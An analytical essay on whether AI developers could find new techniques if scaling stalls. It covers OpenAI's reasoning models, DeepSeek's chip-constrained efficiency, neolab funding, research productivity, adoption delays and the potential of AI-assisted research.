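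OpenAI's managers had an early sign of trouble with larger models in mid-2023, when a smaller test run, code-named Arrakis, went so slowly that a full-sized run looked likely to be very long and expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported this in a December 2024 article on the long delay to GPT-5, which PYMNTS summarises in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. By then, OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for GPT-5.

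That warning was about cost and speed, and it didn't convince Altman that a larger model would perform poorly. In May 2024 he told staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks Orion's main training run probably lasted from that month until September. Hu and Tong explain that researchers may not know how good a model is until its run ends. OpenAI released o1-preview, its reasoning model, on 12 September, so it was ready at about the time OpenAI could first judge Orion properly.

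Members of the o1 team explain their motives in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Noam Brown had built poker programs that played much better when they had time to think, and he wanted to give language models the same ability. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models' mathematics. Brown said that much of the earlier research had failed, but that OpenAI's leaders were convinced something in this direction had to work and kept funding it.

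Chen recalled that pretraining followed by light further training looked so promising that some colleagues asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, with the conviction to start serious work on reasoning, and said it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it. This is good evidence for lock-in, because success with one method made people reluctant to try another even at a rich research company. But a few senior people could still overcome that reluctance while scaling was going well.

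OpenAI's researchers did expect money to become a limit. Noam Brown said on the Latent Space podcast that developers might reach superintelligence by pretraining alone if they had a quadrillion dollars, but that without models that could reason, they would become unable to afford further scaling before they got there. As in Kurzweil's version of the argument, the search for a new method began while pretraining was still producing gains. OpenAI had about three years to search and could fund failed attempts during that time.

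OpenAI moved most of its people to reasoning only after the technique had worked. According to a description of Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), its reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300. The team may have started small because, as Lightman said, OpenAI pursues a direction when the data begin to support it. He said he was unsure himself until a new model scored higher in mathematics than all the special-purpose systems the team had tried.

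Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's early reasoning models each took only 1 to 30 per cent as much training computation as the models they were built on. Multiplying the midpoints of its estimates for GPT-4.5's chips, running time and hourly price gives a cost of about $480 million for the main training run, roughly a tenth of the $5 billion of computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Most of the company's computing that year went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI could make its biggest attempt at scaling and still have plenty of computing left for small, uncertain projects.

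Newspapers also reported Orion's problems too late to frighten investors, because o1-preview had already been on sale for two months and investors could see where the next improvements might come from. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In June 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter had predicted that investment in AI companies would collapse if deep learning really hit a wall. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether developers could keep their funding if news of a stall came before a promising new technique.

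### How much of the technique was new

Reasoning models combined known techniques in a new way. AI Archive's *The New Paradigm (Test Time Compute)* points out that researchers had already published papers on step-by-step answers and on using more computation when answering. In one of those papers, from 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google described a method called STaR, which is close to the basic idea behind reasoning models. They had a model attempt problems, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the model on it.

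Reinforcement learning was older still. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that it had been the most fashionable part of AI until about 2019, when many researchers were using it to play games. After GPT-3 succeeded without it, many of them lost faith and moved to other work. The rise of scaling had helped to reduce interest in the technique that later allowed scaling to continue. But reinforcement learning hadn't been neglected for long, and OpenAI still employed people who understood it.

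OpenAI also kept almost everything it had built. According to Hu and Tong, it made o1 by further training base models like GPT-4. The new models were still large language models running on the same sort of chips. Akkaya called them "fundamentally different" from earlier language models, which may fairly describe how they behave, but developers didn't have to replace their equipment or start again with a new architecture. Even so, OpenAI needed about three years to get from Parascandolo's first experiments to a product.

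Copying the technique was much faster. By November 2024, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were all working on versions of it, according to Hu and Tong's sources. DeepSeek released R1, with a detailed account of its training, about four months after o1-preview. Alexander is therefore right that developers can adopt a proven technique within months, at least when it fits their existing models.

### What competition did next

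Commercial pressure had a clearer effect once reasoning models worked. OpenAI described o1 as an early model that lacked many of ChatGPT's useful features, and Metz (2024) reported its release as an attempt to stay ahead in a crowded market. In October 2024, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said the company could see easy ways to improve these models quickly and hoped to be three steps ahead by the time rivals caught up.

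GPT-5 shows how such pressure can affect the choice between techniques. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have applied reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that this would have needed more time, experiments and good training problems than it had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI gave a smaller model as much reasoning training as it could. Epoch AI is inferring these reasons from outside the company, but they fit the timing.

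The smaller model was a success. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found dramatic improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. OpenAI had failed to get the second jump from a much larger pretraining run.

Competition encouraged OpenAI to exploit the reasoning technique it had just found rather than look for another. A company with a year to spare might have tried the larger model or something riskier, but OpenAI chose the technique that would give it a better product by the summer. If the same pressure had come before anyone had made reasoning work, the quickest way to a better product might have been another round of small improvements to GPT-4o.

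Developers kept working on pretraining. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to use more training computation for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from reasoning would run out and new data centres would open. Chen said in June 2026 that pretraining was still one of the main parts of OpenAI's research. Like Amodei, he trusted researchers to find a way past each new obstacle.

### Whether the gains came from longer answers

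Toby Ord, an Oxford University philosopher who has written a series of analyses of AI scaling, thinks the gains from reasoning models were less impressive than they looked. In October 2025 he argued that most of the improvement came from letting models write longer answers. He estimated that the first reasoning models added only about 1 per cent to the cost of training, but in one of his examples the answers became about 30 times as long. Developers pay for that extra length every time a customer asks a question, whereas they pay for training only once.

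Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training can replace about nine-tenths of pretraining is compatible with this, because a developer may save on training but spend more on each answer. Suppose it saves $180 million on training, but each answer costs 3 cents instead of 0.1 cents. After about 6 billion answers, the saving is gone. In July 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day. If every reply had used that much reasoning, the saving would have lasted less than three days.

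Ord also used OpenAI's charts to estimate how quickly the returns diminish. When a model used 100 times more computation to answer, its score on a mathematics contest rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. He calculated that getting the same increase through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more of it.

Those multiples were manageable at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If pretraining uses 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other developers were close to it. He concluded that developers might no longer be able to turn more computation into more intelligence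 efficiently, and he expected slower progress.

Progress hasn't slowed so far. The best scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose about as fast in the year after GPT-5 as in the year before it. Developers may have found more efficient ways to use reinforcement learning, gained more from pretraining again, or let their models think for longer. The index can't distinguish between these explanations, so its continued rise is evidence against Ord's forecast but doesn't show that he was wrong about where the early gains came from.

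Cheaper computing has also weakened Ord's point about cost. If the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, as Stewart reported, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer disappears in about 16 months. But developers keep using the savings to offer longer answers from better models, and customers have to keep paying for them. If Ord is right, reasoning may have postponed a stall by opening two cheap new ways to scale, which developers can use up. They would then need another new technique, which might not be ready.

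### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek faced a different kind of pressure because American export rules prevented Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. It instead trained its V3 model on the H800, a version for the Chinese market that exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training at 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, and V3 beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

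One design choice accounts for most of the elevenfold difference. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network with many parts that uses only a few of them for each piece of text. It has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but uses 37 billion at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so V3 needed about an eleventh of the calculation. Google researchers, who weren't short of chips, had built even larger mixtures of experts by 2021, so V3 is weaker evidence that scarcity leads to invention than it seems.

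DeepSeek's researchers attribute a narrower set of choices to their hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025) explains that they avoided a common way of dividing each layer between chips during training because the H800's connections were too slow for it. They also limited how many groups of chips the model could send each piece of text to. These engineering changes left the basic approach to building a language model the same.

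Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. But he said one of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text, began with a young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek then gave the researcher a team, which took several months to make the idea work.

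Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3's low cost was roughly what the industry's usual rate of improvement would have predicted by then. His company competes with DeepSeek and he supports the export rules, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. Still, American developers with far more chips were also making their models cheaper, so it is hard to say how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from a shortage of chips.

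DeepSeek was in a position more like that of the British cotton mills than that of a developer whose scaling had stalled. It was short of one input, but it had funding from a profitable hedge fund, and language models were already known to work. As Hicks would have predicted, the company responded by using less of the scarce input. This kind of success can even delay the search for a new technique, because a developer that learns to train the same sort of model for a tenth of the cost can afford to keep scaling it for longer.

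## Who is looking for new techniques, and how long finding one takes

OpenAI and DeepSeek developed their reasoning models while they had other models to improve. Investors have also put billions of dollars into neolabs, which are privately funded AI companies that put long-term research ahead of products and revenue. These companies have little or nothing to sell, but some are looking for the kind of technique developers would need if scaling stalled.

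### How much money neolabs have raised

Estimates of the number of neolabs and the money they have raised differ about fourfold. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026), The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Leonis Capital, a venture capital firm, counted 119 that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, in a report that appears in Chinese as Founder Park's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Another investor, in Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab*, puts the total at $40 billion for more than 40 companies over three years.

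The Economist's and Leonis's figures both average about $790 million per company, so they differ mainly in which companies they include. Leonis includes companies that work on robots, military systems and drug discovery, as well as the French developer Mistral, which has annualised revenue of about $400 million. Only 16 of Leonis's 119 companies disclose any revenue. Fewer than 35 per cent of the companies in The Economist's smaller group had released a commercial product.

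None of these totals measures how much is spent looking for new techniques. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion and offers a service for customising AI models, and Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open model. Both count as neolabs, but neither product requires a replacement for today's methods. The totals also count money raised, which companies may take years to spend.

Leonis sorts its 119 companies by how much it costs to test their ideas and how quickly they could sell the results.

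| Cost of testing | Time to sales | Companies | Share of money | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long | 60 | 60% | Superintelligence, world models, general-purpose robots |
| High | Short | 24 | 30% | Large general models, coding models, military systems |
| Low | Short | 26 | 8% | Small models, image and video generation |
| Low | Long | 9 | 2% | AI for science, safety research |

About 90 per cent of the money has gone to companies whose ideas are expensive to test. Many will need to raise more before they can show that their ideas work, and a stall in scaling could make raising it difficult.

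### What four neolabs are trying

Yann LeCun started AMI Labs, a Paris company, after leaving Meta. He wants to build a world model, which he defines as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). His design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what will happen instead of every word or pixel. In a video of a windy street, for example, it could predict where a car will go without predicting how each leaf will move. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an early version from Meta that let a robot move objects it had never seen. LeCun also wants a second system that acts and learns from the results. This kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

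Ineffable Intelligence is pursuing reinforcement learning. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and wants to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing. This approach suited Go because a program could play millions of games, each with a clear winner. Most work has no such clear result. A system that starts without human knowledge may also succeed too rarely to learn much. Reasoning models avoid this problem by starting from a pretrained model.

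Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), keeps its methods secret, but he has described the problem it wants to solve. He told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Sutskever wants a system more like the second student, one that could start a job knowing little and learn it quickly.

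Sutskever thinks part of the answer may be a better value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. With a good value function, it could learn after 1,000 steps that an approach was failing. He said a value function would save computation, but a model could learn the same things more slowly without one. He considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem.

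Flapping Airplanes, which the brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded with Aidan Smith, wants to train AI with much less data and computation. It raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. By October it had raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The company is also building software that keeps GPUs busier by running different kinds of work on them together, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*. That software would make existing methods cheaper, but learning from far less data would probably take a new technique.

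All four companies seem likely to keep neural networks, and none has publicly said it needs a wholly different kind of computer. Most of their plans would therefore be a bigger change than reasoning models were, but would not replace deep learning. If deep learning stalled, most of this research might stall too.

### Exploratory work at the large developers

Neolabs have much less money than the companies they hope to overtake. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Together with SSI's $8 billion and Flapping Airplanes' $1.2 billion, that makes about $10 billion, or about $2.5 billion a year if the three companies spent it over four years. That combined annual figure is less than half of what Patel said companies such as OpenAI were each spending on experiments in 2025.

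Most of those experiments probably improve the present method, but developers can afford some that don't. Demis Hassabis has said there is a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Google DeepMind splits its effort about evenly between scaling and innovation, as one might expect from a company with that belief. The company announced plans in early 2025 for large models that simulate the world, so neolabs aren't the only ones pursuing world models.

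OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and co-wrote an influential 2017 paper on mixtures of experts. But he has also worked on scaling these architectures, so the hire alone doesn't show that OpenAI is looking for a replacement.

Large developers may test an alternative without committing to it. Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* argues that they are unlikely to pursue text diffusion because their usual word-by-word models are improving well. Google DeepMind had shown an experimental text diffusion model in May 2025, though it kept the usual method for its main Gemini models. That left an opening for a company that believed in diffusion. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor, raised $50 million for a neolab called Inception to develop text diffusion.

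### Money that arrived without a stall

Neolabs raised this money while scaling was still working, which counts against the idea that nobody will pay for alternatives until there is a crisis. It fits Kurzweil's version of the argument better, because some investors seem to be preparing for scaling to end before it does. According to Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות*, some attribute the wave of neolabs to a feeling that scaling is becoming exhausted, but Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

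Investors also have reasons to fund neolabs other than fear of a stall. OpenAI and Anthropic began as research organisations, and investors who missed the chance to back them early want to find the next one. A strong research team also has value even if its idea fails, because a larger company may buy the team. Leonis compares pricing a neolab to an auction for researchers who leave large companies, in which a high valuation helps to recruit more of them.

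This makes the funding fragile. Biotechnology companies also need years of investment before they have sales, but they can show investors the results of each phase of clinical trials. Neolabs have no comparable set of common tests. In late 2025, Thinking Machines sought a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its previous one, but the deal fell through. The public evidence about its research had not changed by a comparable amount.

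Researchers know that the opportunity may not last. Ermon told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Mint) that it was "now or never" for him. A stall in scaling could make investors more interested in alternatives but less willing to fund them, as start-ups found when venture funding fell. The companies that usually rescue failed start-ups might also be short of money. Nvidia is a particular risk because it has invested in 34 of Leonis's 119 companies, and a stall would probably reduce its chip sales.

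Potential returns are also higher for ideas that are cheap to test. Leonis considers a superintelligence company worth $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it has a product. If the company were eventually worth $100 billion, today's investors would get back only about 2.5 times their money. A company worth $1 billion that needs $300 million more would return about 87 times their money if it reached the same value. Nervous investors might therefore keep funding a few small companies after giving up on the large ones.

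If scaling stalls, neolabs will still have the money they have raised, and those without customers have no revenue to lose. A neolab with $1 billion in cash could continue for ten years if it spent $100 million a year, or for two years if it spent $500 million a year on computing. A small neolab that hasn't promised to buy too much equipment could therefore outlast a much larger developer.

If the neolabs failed, their researchers might not return to universities. Ermon said he was seeing more turnover in academia than at any time in his decade of teaching, and worried that it would become harder to train the next generation. Neolabs have therefore added to the search for new techniques but also moved some of it out of universities, which could leave fewer people in places where they can work on an unfashionable method for years.

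### Whether more researchers find more ideas

Even if the money stayed, it might buy less progress than it used to. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from the equation

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35 per cent a year. Chipmakers kept up that pace for decades, but by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate, an industry has to double its researchers every ten years just to keep progressing at the same pace.

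Bloom and his co-authors count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This accounts for companies that hire better-paid people, but it can't show whether some of the work was on something other than transistors. They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine, so the pattern doesn't depend on chips alone.

AI may be following the same pattern. The number of people in the field grew enormously during the period when Ho and colleagues measured steady gains in training efficiency. As an invented example, if the same yearly improvement now takes ten times as many researchers, each researcher's productivity has fallen by 90 per cent. If a stall then drove away half of them, the rate of improvement would halve.

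This is a better guide to the steady improvement of one method than to the discovery of another. A new technique might give researchers many easy improvements to find, as reasoning training did at first. But Bloom and his co-authors also studied the whole American economy, where people start new lines of research all the time, and found that research productivity still halved about every 13 years. New lines of research have helped sustain growth, but they haven't stopped ideas from getting harder to find.

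### Most of the progress may come from a few large changes

The total number of researchers may matter less if a few discoveries produce most of the gains. Hans Gundlach and co-authors found evidence that they do in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They began with an estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became.

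The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in earlier papers added less than another tenfold, so the total was less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the supposed progress still seemed to be unexplained.

Gundlach and his co-authors compared models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with the amount of computation, while most other improvements helped about equally at every scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transformer needs C units of computation to reach some level of performance and an LSTM needs C^1.3. The transformer is then C^0.3 times as efficient, which is about 8 times at 1,000 units and 500 times at a billion. When they extended their measured trends to large models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the change to the transformer.

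The result depends on extending trends from fairly small experiments and leaves about a threefold difference unexplained. If it is right, one idea could end a stall even if hundreds of ordinary improvements could not. Extra researchers would then help mainly by making it more likely that someone finds and recognises such an idea.

It would also be easy to miss in a small test, as the transformer would have been in image recognition. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing each idea at several sizes and comparing how quickly results improve as size increases. This costs more than a single small test but much less than training a leading model.

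A stall might also slow measured progress in algorithms. If part of the transformer's growing advantage came from developers training larger models each year, that part would stop growing when their budgets did.

### Finding an idea and proving that it works

The first successful test of an idea can be very cheap, as it was for AlexNet and the transformer. The transformer paper's largest translation model trained on eight GPUs for three and a half days, or 672 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1,300. By comparison, the main training run for GPT-4.5 cost roughly $480 million, by the earlier estimate.

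That $1,300 leaves out salaries and all the ideas that failed. In a made-up example, a developer tests 200 ideas at $500,000 each, including its researchers' time, for $100 million in total. It then gives the ten best a larger test at $20 million each, for another $200 million. One succeeds, and the developer spends $500 million on a full-sized model. If a stall left it with only $300 million, the developer could still find the technique but would need someone else to pay for the final model.

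Sutskever told Patel that a lack of computing power used to be the main obstacle. In the 1990s, he said, researchers with good ideas could build only very small demonstrations, which "did not convince anyone". In November 2025, he thought SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was right.

Eight months later, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of SSI's shares, according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). SSI says the money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Sutskever said that the company now had research worth scaling. This is consistent with his earlier view, because he had always said that large computers would help to build the best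 system. But it shows that a company may soon need billions of dollars for chips even if its founder thinks ideas are scarcer.

Nvidia saw some of SSI's confidential research before it invested, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Its investment is therefore better evidence of promising research than a famous founder's reputation is, but Nvidia also gains a customer that had mostly used Google's chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It also repeated unconfirmed rumours that SSI had a model that could update itself as it read.

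### How long new techniques took to reach wide use

Years can pass between a successful small test and a widely used product. The table gives the delay for six techniques. The dates are approximate because people can disagree about which paper came first and when a technique became widely used.

| Technique | Early paper | Example of wide use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Leading open language models, 2023–24 | about 32 years |
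| LSTM | 1997 | Google's speech recognition, 2015 | 18 years |
| Diffusion models for images | 2015 | Public image generators, 2022 | 7 years |
| Training on human preferences | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google Search, 2019 | 2 years |
| Training on a model's own successful reasoning | 2022 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | 2 years |

The median delay is six years. The newer techniques spread faster, partly because developers already had enough computing power to use them. Mixtures of experts and LSTMs did not spread until larger data sets and faster chips were available.

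These examples all succeeded, so they can't show how long a typical idea takes or how many ideas never work. They also leave out the years before the first paper, when researchers may have tried many other things. Six years is too long an estimate for an idea that fits existing models well, but it may be far too short for one that nobody has had yet.

Some alternatives may already be partway from proposal to wide use. LeCun set out his plan for world models in 2022, so a six-year delay would bring them into wide use in 2028, only a year later if scaling stalled in 2027. But investors in neolabs often speak of longer periods. A partner at Sequoia Capital, which backed Flapping Airplanes, told the Wall Street Journal that he was interested in a 22-year-old who would spend the next ten years trying to find AGI.

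### Whether AI systems could shorten the search

Developers may be able to use AI models as well as human researchers to find new techniques. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to assess how much of it Claude had led. The figure doesn't show how much faster the research went, or whether Claude produced any of the main ideas.

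OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

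An independent test gave less encouraging results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure how often this happens, though they suggest that an AI system can write the code and run the experiments without the judgement to turn them into good research.

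Suppose a share s of research consists of tasks that AI systems can do k times faster. The whole project then goes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. If AI systems do half the work ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times faster, because people take as long as before over the other half. If they do 90 per cent of it at that speed, it goes about 5.3 times faster. Training runs also take time, and no researcher can shorten the wait just by thinking more quickly.

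This would help more if the missing idea were large and took years to find. In the earlier example of a 27-month interruption, developers spent only six months finding a technique. If AI systems cut that to one month, the interruption would still last 22 months. But if the search would otherwise take six years, making it five times faster would save almost five years. AI systems could therefore make the greatest difference if a large part of deep learning stalled, provided they were good enough to find a replacement.

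AI systems that do research might also be useful when developers are short of money. A developer could run them on chips that a stall had left idle, instead of hiring more people. Human researchers and AI systems would then need the same chips to test their ideas, but a stall might leave enough for both.

Automated research has produced good results within limits that people set. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used 800 GPUs to run a program that designed neural networks. It tried 12,800 designs, and the best came close to the leading human designs for recognising small images. But Zoph and Le had chosen the parts the program could use. The following year, people at Google invented the transformer, which soon mattered far more.

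Today's AI systems have much more freedom, since they can read papers, write new programs and propose designs. They should be especially good at problems with quick, reliable tests. For example, they could try thousands of ways to train a small model with less data, then repeat the best ones at several sizes. Training with less data is close to what Flapping Airplanes wants to achieve. It is harder to test whether a system will learn a job well over several years, or whether a world model will help with every kind of planning.

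The cause of the stall would matter too. If developers ran out of affordable computing power, their latest models might still be excellent at research. If models stopped improving because they couldn't generalise beyond familiar problems, as Sutskever fears, they might be bad at finding an unfamiliar solution. They could still save human researchers a lot of work, but people would have to supply more of the ideas.

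How much AI systems can help may therefore depend on when scaling stalls. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi thinks that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if present trends continue, though he says they also might not. If scaling stalled after they arrived, developers could have many AI researchers to look for new techniques. If it stalled earlier, developers would have to start with their existing models, which might not get much better until someone found the missing technique.
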